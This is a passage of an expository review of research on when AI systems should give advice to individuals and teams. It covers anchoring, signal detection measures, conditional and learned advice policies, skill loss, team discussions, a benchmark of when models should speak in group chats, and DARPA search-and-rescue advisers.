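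People may also look for evidence that supports what they have already chosen. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that participants gathered more information about the option they had picked, especially if they were confident in it, and then tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. If the same is true of AI advice, software should show people the evidence against their answer rather than leave them to find it. That would fit Everett and colleagues' trial, in which doctors often revised their diagnoses after the software automatically compared their answers with the AI's.

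The precision of the first answer may matter too. According to *Belief updating in decision-variable space*, more finely graded choices pull later choices towards them more strongly. A doctor who has entered a risk of exactly 35% might therefore be harder to persuade than one who has only marked the risk as "high", though participants in that experiment did not receive advice from an AI.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, cites earlier findings that advice raises people's certainty more when it agrees with their first judgment. In the pathology study, experts who were more confident working alone relied less on the AI, but the effect was very small. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale went with a 0.03 drop in reliance, measured from 0 to 1.

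If people avoid reopening a judgment because it takes effort, paying them to be right should make them more willing to do it. Haduong and Smith asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's prediction and let them revise. Among the 85 workers in the analysis, those with fixed pay changed 11.6% of their answers, while those who lost part of a bonus for each mistake changed 16.3%. Motivation may therefore explain part of people's reluctance, but even the workers who could lose money kept most of their answers. Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 49% and 48%.

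Effort may also limit the benefit of making people answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three interventions meant to make people think harder failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions worked particularly poorly for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

### Following more and choosing better

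A change in timing can affect how readily people follow the AI in general or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues make much the same distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss. A stronger anchor and reluctance to reopen a case mostly affect how readily people follow the AI. Forming an independent view first could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as it seems to have done for the physicians in the *Management Science* experiment.

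Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard method for measuring how well people distinguish a signal from noise. They consider only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. *H* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

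c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0, 84% at about 1 and 16% at about −1. The first measure, d′, is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and it is zero if they accept both equally often. The second, c, is their general tendency to reject advice, and it is negative for people who readily accept advice and positive for people who readily reject it.

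Suppose one doctor accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while another accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. They differ only in c, which is about −0.5 for the first doctor and +0.5 for the second.

### When early advice wins and when it loses

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, and a person who doesn't follow it is right 60% of the time. When people see the advice early, they follow it 90% of the time if it is right and 70% if it is wrong. When they see it late, those rates fall to 60% and 30%.

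With early advice, when the AI is right, 90% of people follow it and are right, and 60% of the remaining 10% are right anyway, which makes 96%. When the AI is wrong, only the 30% who reject its advice can be right, and 60% of them are, which makes 18%. The same steps for late advice give 84% and 42%. Overall accuracy is therefore:

early: 0.96*a* + 0.18(1 − *a*)

late: 0.84*a* + 0.42(1 − *a*)

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
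|---|---|---|
| Early advice | 80.4% | 57% |
| Late advice | 75.6% | 63% |

The two lines cross at *a* = 2/3 because late advice lowers accuracy by 12 points when the AI is right and raises it by 24 when the AI is wrong.

Berger and colleagues' formulas, applied to these rates, give a d′ of 0.76 for early advice and 0.78 for late advice, while c rises from −0.90 to +0.14. People in the example therefore judge late advice about as well as early advice, but follow it less. These values only approximate Berger and colleagues' measures, because the example counts all cases and not just disagreements.

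The result would be different if seeing advice late made people better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose they followed it 90% of the time when it was right and only 30% when it was wrong. They would then make the right decision in 96% of the cases where the AI was right and 42% of the cases where it was wrong, and late advice would be at least as good as early advice however accurate the AI was. If an experiment reports only how often people followed the AI overall, readers can't distinguish this improvement from a simple drop in reliance.

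Among other simplifications, the example assumes that people are right 60% of the time whether or not the AI is, but the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If people who don't follow the AI are right 70% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, late advice lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 16 when it is wrong. Early and late advice then give equal accuracy when the AI is right 64% of the time, instead of 67%. Late advice helps less than in the example when the AI is wrong, because people who reject bad advice are more likely to make the same mistake on their own, though it also does less harm when the AI is right.

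The example also assumes that people follow the AI at the same rate whether it is right 50% or 80% of the time. Real users would probably notice the difference after a while. The example also treats everyone who rejects the advice as equally accurate, though those who reject it may be the ones who know the case best.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

Berger and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by never showing the AI's answer to the people judging a case. In their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, one person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI, so the result depends on how well people can do the task itself.

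The researchers tested the procedure on data from ten earlier experiments, in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the colon, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI help, paired them in every possible way and worked out what the procedure would have decided. They then compared the accuracy of those decisions with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

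The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall, though in four of them the margin of error included no difference. Compared with AI advice that came with explanations or other extra information, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so their judgment was of little use for breaking ties.

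Most of the procedure's benefit came from people's reluctance to change their minds. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were inclined to reject both. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

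Out of 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. People given advice would correctly settle 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13, or about 17 or 18 in total. Tiebreakers would correctly settle 15 and 6, or 21 in total, the same number as always siding with the AI. On these averages, using a tiebreaker keeps a human in charge of the decision but adds little accuracy beyond what the AI could provide alone.

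These figures don't show whether early or late advice is better, because Berger and colleagues combined experiments that gave advice from the start with experiments that gave it after a first answer. Where people had not recorded a first answer, the researchers had to estimate how often they switched answers by comparing them with a group that had no AI.

The procedure also needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage over a single advised person comes from that extra judgment. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, makes a fairer comparison in this respect, with a majority vote among three people. Across six datasets, replacing one of the three with an AI raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points and required 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

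A second judgment is worth less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. The companion paper's simulations vary how much people agree with each other and with the AI. The procedure could beat both the AI alone and the three-person vote when the AI was slightly more accurate than people and everyone's judgments were independent, but it could never beat both when people and the AI made nearly identical decisions.

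The procedure needs competent people even when judgments are independent. In the worked example, where people are right 60% of the time, it would be right in 74.4% of cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time, which is worse than either early or late advice. With an AI that is right half the time, it would be right in 60% of cases, between the results for early and late advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled staff as tiebreakers, so that a senior doctor would see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree.

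## Should the AI advise on every decision?

Constant advice is the simplest policy, and the alternatives have not reliably done better. Accuracy has usually stayed about the same when people had to ask for advice, or saw it only when they disagreed with the AI. Systems that learn when advice is likely to help, and show it only then, have done better in some experiments, but they withhold information from the person who has to decide.

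### Advice on request or on disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested on-demand and conditional advice in three preregistered experiments. In a task resembling a passport check, online participants decided whether two face photographs showed the same person. The AI, a real face-recognition model, judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often.

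In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. When the AI was right, people did slightly better with constant advice, because with on-demand advice they often skipped an answer that would have helped. When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better with on-demand advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

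People agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its answer. Kokje and colleagues think this is because people ask when they can't decide, and someone without a firm view has little reason to reject an answer. If so, asking doesn't make advice more persuasive, because people would have followed the advice in those cases anyway.

Another possibility is that people value information more when they have chosen to get it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) suggests this, based on an experiment on spotting fraudulent emails. People followed the AI's answer 96% of the time when they had requested it, compared with 85% when the software showed it unasked. The comparison covered the same set of emails, but people who could ask still chose which ones to ask about, so their uncertainty about those emails could also explain the result.

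A request for more information can also be a sign that the person doubts the AI. In Kokje and colleagues' second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar it rated the two faces. They asked for the score on 12.6% of pairs, and agreed with the AI less often when they did. They asked more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%), so their doubts had some basis. But they also rejected correct verdicts more often after asking, and overall accuracy was again no better than when the score was always shown.

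The third experiment, with 86 people, tested conditional advice. Participants answered first, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again. They were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. With constant advice they were right 92.3% of the time, which was not significantly different. Both groups of answers were better than those people gave without any advice. The table shows where the mistakes came from, as a share of all decisions:

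| | Constant advice | Conditional advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected the AI's right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person gave the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person gave the AI's wrong answer without seeing it | — | 1.9% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Conditional advice seems to cut over-reliance by more than half, from 2.1% to 0.9%. But it doesn't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because they don't disagree. When those cases are counted, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often with conditional advice (2.8%) than with constant advice (2.1%).

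When the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question, conditional advice can only lower accuracy. People who start with the right answer may switch away from it, and people who start with the wrong one get no warning because the AI agrees with them. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 74% for first answers to 62% for final ones. Conditional advice can only help when the AI is right, and accuracy on those pairs rose from 89% to 96%. The policy helped overall here because the AI was so often right.

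Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice or showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This conclusion fits the first two experiments better than the third. People who saw conditional advice rejected 41% of the correct verdicts that contradicted them, but as a share of all decisions, they rejected correct verdicts less often than people with constant advice. The participants were not professionals. The results for wrong advice are less certain than the rest because, in the third experiment, the AI was wrong about only three of the pairs that each person judged under each policy.

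Another problem with on-demand advice is that some people rarely ask for it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking were unlikely to request help. Designers therefore can't assume that the people who need advice will request it.

### Checks that an adviser starts

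Professionals may worry about how clients will see them if they consult an AI, or if an AI corrects them unasked. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students who needed a course schedule from a human adviser. The adviser worked alone, called up an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged problems automatically. Some advisers made no mistakes and others at first missed an invalid course, but every student ended up with a correct schedule.

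Participants trusted advisers less after a mistake, and they did not trust the AI more for catching it. Whether the adviser or the software started the check made no significant difference to trust in the adviser, the AI or the two as a team. The drop in trust after a mistake tended to be smallest with automatic checks, but this could be chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it only tested an AI that was never wrong.

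On this evidence, appearances give little reason to prefer either kind of check. How many mistakes each would catch matters more, but Kim and colleagues did not test this because they scripted every correction. Automatic checks have an advantage, since an adviser who hasn't noticed a mistake may see no reason to ask for one.

### Letting a learned rule decide

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained software to decide when advice was worth showing. They used the bail task from Green and Chen's experiment, in which people estimate the risk that a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. Their system worked as follows:

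1. The person reads about the defendant and enters a risk estimate.
2. A statistical model makes its own estimate, which stays hidden.
3. A second model, the advising rule, uses the case and both estimates to predict whether the statistical model is closer to the truth than the person.
4. If so, the person sees the statistical model's estimate and may revise. If not, the person's first estimate stands.

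To train the rule, Noti and Chen used 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labeled each estimate "advise" if the statistical model had come closer than the person to what the defendant went on to do, and "don't advise" otherwise. About a third were labeled "advise".

They then tested the rule on 1,096 online workers, who judged 50 defendants each. For one group, the learned rule determined when to show advice. Other groups never saw advice, saw it at random, or always saw it after making a first estimate. For a last group, the researchers used the known outcomes to show advice exactly when it was better than the person's estimate. No real system could do this, but it shows how much a perfect rule could achieve. In the table, the squared-error score is the one Green and Chen used, and the simple score is 1 minus the size of the error. Higher is better for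 both.

| Policy | Squared-error score | Simple score | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | 0.560 | — |
| Random advice | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Constant advice | 0.770 | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| Learned rule | 0.781 | 0.622 | 0.81 |
| Perfect rule | 0.825 | 0.653 | 0.79 |
| Statistical model alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | — |

The learned rule beat constant advice on both scores while showing advice in only 37% of cases. It was right about whether to show advice 74% of the time. The gap between the learned rule and the perfect rule suggests that better predictions could bring much larger gains. But the constant-advice group used a two-step workflow, so the experiment didn't compare the rule with advice shown from the start.

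Part of the benefit may come from people taking rare advice more seriously, which Noti and Chen call the scarcity effect. In the random group, people who happened to get advice less often moved further towards it when they received it.

The learned rule also changed the kind of mistakes people made, which can't be seen in the average scores. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with constant advice wrongly rated 38% of the defendants who did not reoffend or miss court as high risk, compared with 23% for people with the learned rule. But people with the learned rule wrongly rated 51% of the defendants who did reoffend or miss court as low risk, compared with 42% for people with constant advice. A court might not want to reduce the first kind of error if the second increases, and a rule trained only to reduce average error does not account for that preference.

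### Predicting whether advice will help

Advice that is better than a person's own answer doesn't help if the person ignores it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that also estimates how likely the person is to accept a recommendation, based partly on how confident they are. Giacchetta and colleagues go a step further and predict the effect of showing the advice:

value of showing advice = P(person is wrong without it) − P(person is wrong with it)

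Suppose people get one case wrong 30% of the time alone and 20% of the time with advice, so showing the advice reduces errors by 10 percentage points. On a harder case, they are wrong 50% of the time alone but 55% of the time with advice, because the AI is often wrong too. The software should not show advice on the harder case, since doing so raises the error rate by 5 points. A rule that offers help whenever a case looks difficult would show it anyway.

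Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without advice, so Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the two probabilities from different people who judged the same cases. Under their rule, the AI shows advice only where the estimated value of doing so is positive. If there is a limit on how often it may advise, it does so in the cases where that value is highest.

In a test on recorded decisions about emails, showing advice every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while letting the rule choose when to show it, on up to 30% of emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. Constant advice helped people identify objects in blurry images, raising accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the rule did only slightly better, at 86%.

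They then ran live experiments with 545 people to compare the rule with on-demand advice. Each person classified 20 emails or images and could receive advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. With images, people were right 80% of the time when the rule decided when to show advice and 77% when they decided for themselves. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a significant difference. People would have been right on 85% of the emails if they had always followed the AI's answer when the rule showed it, but they were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for.

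Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best over time. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' system chose among four kinds of support, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice on demand. It learned from data on 142 people who received the four kinds at random while choosing exercises for patients, and the researchers then tested it on groups of 316 and 964 people. When they trained it to maximize accuracy, people made consistently better decisions than with any other kind of support. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a more recent system that can suggest an action, give a memory hint or do nothing, and learns whether each hint would help enough to justify intervening.

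Reinforcement learning can also account for how advice given now affects people's attention to later advice. In a simulation from *When not to help*, a policy that planned ahead led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. It withheld advice in familiar situations so that the simulated person would still pay attention in difficult ones. That result depends on the model's assumptions about attention, and no real people took part.

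### When there is no time to think

People under time pressure may want advice sooner, but have less time to check it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 316 people did logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants worked against a timer. Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or merely acceptable answers that people also gave.

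| Policy | No timer: accuracy | No timer: seconds per puzzle | No timer: over-reliance | Timer: accuracy | Timer: seconds per puzzle | Timer: over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | — | 51% | 44 | — |
| Advice from the start | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

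Without the timer, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With the timer, people who saw the AI's advice from the start were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who answered before seeing it. They were about as accurate, but copied more of the AI's mistakes. An emergency department might accept more copied mistakes if speed matters more than avoiding them.

The best policy also seemed to depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided people into those who over-relied on the AI more and those who over-relied less. On hard puzzles with a timer, the people who over-relied more got 55% right when they saw advice from the start and 70% when they had to answer first. Those who over-relied less were about equally accurate either way, and faster with early advice. People's over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted their over-reliance in the next ten,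 so software could in principle use early behavior to identify who should answer before seeing advice. The researchers found these patterns in data they had already collected and did not test a system that used them.

When people had no timer, they over-relied more on early advice if they saw it on only some puzzles. This scarcity effect disappeared under time pressure, when they over-relied heavily on early advice however often it appeared.

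### What happens to people's own skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but they did worse and gave up more often once they had to work without it. The AI gave complete answers immediately, so designers still need to ask whether showing less would do less damage.

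Noti and Chen's experiment offers some evidence that advising people selectively improves their own judgment. When a learned rule decided whether to show advice, people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the statistical model's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for people with constant advice and 52% for people with none. The rule showed people less advice as they improved. However, the improvement was weak when measured against what the defendants actually did.

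Constant advice also made people imitate the model, even in cases that people judged well without it. The model never gave a risk of 0%, and people who saw its estimate every time almost never did either. People without advice chose 0% in about one case in ten, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People advised under the learned rule also continued to choose 0%.

Making people ask for advice may not protect their skill if asking is too easy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used a simulated AI more when asking was easier, and those who had requested help did worse after losing access to it. That may be because people who found the puzzles hard asked more often. Later performance was more closely tied to how much reasoning people had done themselves than to how often they had asked. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested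 a tool that guides people towards more targeted requests. Its users retained more of what they had learned than people with an ordinary AI helper.

Software can also advise on every decision and still leave people some thinking to do. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri tested this in *Precise or Broad?* with a game in which players drive an electric car along a highway and decide when to charge it. Precise advice gave an exact figure, such as "charge 60%". Broad advice gave a principle, such as charging enough for the next two stretches of road. The timing and frequency were the same for both, so only the form of the advice differed.

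In the larger of their two experiments, with 400 people, players with precise advice achieved 98% of the possible time savings, compared with 92% for players with broad advice. The researchers then took the advice away. Among players who had received no explanations and stayed on a familiar route, those who had received broad advice did better once the traffic forecasts changed, at 87% compared with 72%. On a longer, unfamiliar route, the type of advice made no difference. In the smaller experiment, with 90 people, players who had received precise advice still did better after losing it if the route stayed the same. Broad advice therefore seems to help most when later problems differ somewhat, but not too much, from the ones people practiced on.

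Maximizing learning directly has proved difficult. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained one version of their system to teach people about exercise and another to make their decisions more accurate. People learned significantly more with the teaching version only in the first experiment, and only among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Kokje and colleagues did not test people without the AI afterwards, so their experiments don't show how conditional advice affects people's skill.

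### Keeping advice from the person responsible

A doctor who signs a wrong diagnosis will be blamed for it even if the software had the right answer and did not show it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants held mistakes against the human adviser even when the AI corrected them. The researchers interpret this as a sign that responsibility stays with the human, though they did not ask participants about responsibility directly.

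This objection applies mainly to learned rules. People with on-demand advice can always look, and people with conditional advice on a yes-or-no question can tell that the AI agrees if nothing appears. But when a learned rule shows nothing, the AI may agree, or it may disagree and the rule may have predicted that showing the advice wouldn't help. Withholding advice isn't neutral either. *The Value of AI Advice* treats it as equivalent to recommending the person's own first answer. Noti and Chen acknowledge that someone could misuse this kind of technology to push people towards decisions that are bad for them.

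More information can lead to worse decisions, as it did for the people judging emails. Noti and Chen found the same problem in Green and Chen's data. In 36% of cases, people's first estimates were better than the model's, and seeing the model's estimate made them worse about a third of the time. Constant advice leaves people to work out for themselves when the AI is wrong, which they tend to do badly. A doctor who wants to make the best diagnosis might reasonably choose to have some advice filtered out.

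That is a good argument for hiding some advice by default, but a weaker one for blocking access to it. Software could tell people that it filters its advice, let them open any hidden answer, and keep a record of what it withheld. People might rarely open hidden answers, since participants in Kokje and colleagues' study asked for advice on only about a quarter of pairs. Those who did might follow bad advice more readily because they had asked for it, so this design would need testing. When one missed warning could lead to a death, a doctor should be able to see advice hidden by a rule that is wrong about a quarter of the time, as Noti and Chen's was.

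## When should an AI speak to a team?

The few experiments on this question suggest that an AI should share useful facts early in a team's discussion. Giving the team an answer early can help if the answer is good, but it is riskier because members tend to adopt even a poor answer and reason together less. Researchers have rarely tested the timing of messages separately from their content in teams that work under time pressure.

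### What changes in a group

A message to a whole team can lead everyone into the same mistake. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote. The group is then right 78.4% of the time. If all three instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls to 75% because nobody is left to outvote a wrong answer. Team members often share the same training and information, so their mistakes overlap and they lose less accuracy by all following the AI.

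An AI's message can also improve a team's discussion or replace it. Team members often know different things, and the best choice may become clear only when they put their facts together. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Groups tend to miss the best choice because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows and agree too soon. An AI could bring a neglected fact into the discussion, but it could also give an answer that ends the discussion before the one person who knows something different has spoken.

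### An early answer

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams worked on a prediction task. In the first, the researchers varied whether and when a team received an algorithm's advice. Teams made better decisions when the advice came earlier, because they adopted it more readily.

Early advice also led members to put less effort into making sense of the problem together and working out how the available clues related to the outcome. A person working alone may also think less after seeing an answer, but a team additionally loses whatever its members would have told each other.

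The second experiment found the same effects and also varied the algorithm's quality. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made teams perform worse because they relied on it more and had reasoned less on their own. Similarly, individuals do better with early advice than with later advice only if the AI is accurate enough.

The paper also argues that late advice helps a team build expertise over the long term. That would fit Liu's finding that people did worse on their own after working with AI help, but a laboratory experiment allows little time to observe expertise developing.

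### Early facts

Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It depends on the timing*, tested a chatbot that shared facts but gave no answer. Forty-seven teams of four met by video call, acted as consultants to a drinks company and ranked five new energy drinks by likely profit. No member had all 25 relevant facts. Members read their own information for 10 minutes and then had 15 minutes to talk.

The chatbot joined about half of the teams at the start of the discussion and the others at the halfway point. In both cases, it posted the same three important facts, two minutes apart. At least one member already had each of these facts, so the team could have found them all by talking.

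Teams with the early chatbot scored 8.24 out of 12 on average, and teams with the late one scored 6.54. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than the effects of order in Green and Chen's experiment, though 47 teams is a small sample.

Yan and Gurkan attribute the difference to a "ripple effect", in which people who see a chatbot share information start to do the same. They used software that scores how logical and structured language is, from 1 to 99. In the first half of the discussion, teams with the chatbot scored 30.3 and teams still waiting for it scored 22.6. The scores did not differ significantly in the second half. Members of the early-chatbot teams also rated their teammates' information as more valuable compared with the chatbot's. A related abstract, listed beside *It Depends on the Timing* in the US National Science Foundation's repository, reports that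 in the same comparison, teams with an early chatbot shared more varied information and did more to combine it.

A simpler explanation is that the early teams had longer to use the facts. They had all three after about 4 minutes, with 11 minutes left, while the late teams saw the third fact with about 3.5 minutes left. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment can't separate them. Every team had a chatbot, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the late chatbot helped a little, did nothing or hindered the team.

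The chatbot was also very simple. A researcher secretly operated it, and it never replied to anyone. A current model could follow the discussion and identify the fact the team needed, which might make a late message more useful than it was in this study.

### Should facts and answers come at different times?

In the two lines of research, teams reasoned together less after an early answer, while early facts were associated with more analytical discussion. A plausible reason is that new facts give people something to discuss, while an answer makes further discussion seem unnecessary. If so, an AI should share facts as soon as the team can use them, but wait to give its answer until the members have said what they know.

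In the INSEAD experiments, however, early advice led to better decisions overall, even though the teams reasoned less. Waiting to give the answer makes most sense when the algorithm may be poor, when members have information it lacks, or when the team will later have to manage without it. Neither experiment compared facts and answers at both times on the same task, so the case for timing them differently remains an inference.

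The distinction between sharing facts and giving an answer can also be unclear. Yan and Gurkan knew the correct ranking and chose three facts that were critical to it. An AI that picks three facts out of 25 is already partly recommending an option, and a bad selection could mislead a team just as an early wrong answer would.

Advice about how to work together may need different timing again. ResponseSource's *Interrupting discussions improves decision making* describes Professor Fisher's experiments with 124 three-person groups, which received advice from humans, not AI. Groups made better decisions when advice interrupted their discussion than when they got the same advice beforehand, even if only a few minutes earlier. Once the discussion had started, the exact moment made no significant difference, according to HRZone, a human resources website. Fisher found that groups also valued the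 advice more when it interrupted them. They may have needed to run into a problem before they could see why the advice mattered, whereas a fact about an energy drink is useful from the start.

### When do people in a conversation want to hear from an AI?

So far, the measure of good timing has been the quality of the team's decision. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, instead asked the people in a conversation when they would have welcomed a message. Their benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, came out in October 2026. They collected the data in four steps:

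1. Groups of two to four people chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either about a research topic or to plan a trip or event.
2. They reread the chat and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus ticket.
3. Each member separately marked the ideal point for each message and the range of points where it would have been acceptable, or said that it should never appear.
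4. They saw each other's choices and could change their own.

Asking participants about timing produced 1,091 judgments about 384 messages, from 89 people in 35 conversations. Earlier tests often used invented conversations or asked outsiders to judge the timing. Asking the participants is an improvement because a transcript can't show when people would have welcomed information that nobody gave them.

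Group members often disagreed about the best moment for a message. They all chose the same ideal point for only 30% of messages, and for one message in ten, their earliest and latest choices were at least 19 turns apart. A turn is one message in the chat, and the median conversation had 52. Group members agreed more about which moments were acceptable, and for 77% of messages, at least one point fell within everyone's acceptable range. Discussion did little to settle the differences, since people kept their original ideal point in 85% of the judgments they revisited.

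Some of this disagreement seems reasonable. People tended to agree on when the AI should answer a direct question about a bus fare, but a suggestion about snacks could fit when the group first mentioned food or when it returned to the subject much later. An AI that addresses a group therefore can't expect to speak at everyone's preferred moment, though it can often find one that nobody minds.

Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models, which had to decide when to post them. In the live test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time, chose after each turn whether to post, and could not go back. In an easier version it could also see the next five turns, and in the easiest it saw the whole conversation first. The researchers also gave the live test to people who had not been in the conversations. The last column of the table covers only the messages whose acceptable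 ranges overlapped.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal point | Acceptable to at least one person | Acceptable to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

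The models' main mistake in the live test was speaking too soon. They posted 46.4% of their messages before any participant thought it acceptable, and 1.0% after everyone thought it too late. The outsiders posted 39.7% of theirs too early. They did slightly better than the average model, but they placed only 192 messages, so the gap of about five points in the first column could be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's ideal point 32.8% of the time, more often than the outsiders did.

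Timing is hard partly because a small chance of error at each turn adds up. Suppose the right moment to speak is 20 turns away, and a model has a 5% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn before then. Because it can't take a message back, one mistake is enough, and it has a 64% chance of speaking too early.

The models also seem to have based their decisions to post on relevance, and rarely on timing. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that the models gave for posting. In 92.8% of cases, the only reason was that the message fitted the current topic. In 0.14%, the reason explicitly addressed whether to wait for a better moment. Different instructions might improve this, but the researchers didn't test any.

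This complaint about early messages is compatible with Yan and Gurkan's finding that earlier was better. Their teams had to rank all five drinks, so the three facts were relevant from the start. In a chat about a trip, by contrast, hotel prices are a distraction until somebody brings up hotels. The best rule may be to share facts as soon as they become relevant, which is often later than the earliest possible moment.

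People's preferences are also an uncertain guide to what helps them. Yan and Gurkan's teams rated the chatbot about equally valuable whether it came early or late, although teams that got it early made better decisions. Wang and colleagues measured only preferences, and participants didn't see the AI's messages until the chat was over, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a well-timed message would have led to a better plan. It also treats each message separately, although a group might welcome one interruption but not five.

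### AI advisers in a search-and-rescue game

Teams in an emergency have less time to read messages and recover from distractions. The US military's research agency, DARPA, studied such teams in its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program. In the program's third study, teams of three searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft for injured victims. *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of the teams' conversations, reports that each team played two 17-minute missions, starting with 2 minutes of planning.

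The medic could identify injuries, the engineer could clear rubble, and the transporter moved fastest. They needed each other because each injury had its own drop-off point and the most serious cases needed two people at once. Each team had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* that the AI advisers could see everything the players did and saw, but did not know in advance where the victims were. The AI advisers could send short text messages to one, two or all three players.

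The advisers timed their messages in different ways. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes an adviser that tracked teamwork and ignored the details of the rescue. It received information from other programs, such as how hard the team was working and which requests for help had gone unanswered. Each kind of message had a trigger. If a player had ignored at least two requests from a teammate, the adviser could point this out. If the team had been mostly idle for a while, it could ask whether something was wrong. It could also remind the team to explore early in the mission and to stop exploring later.

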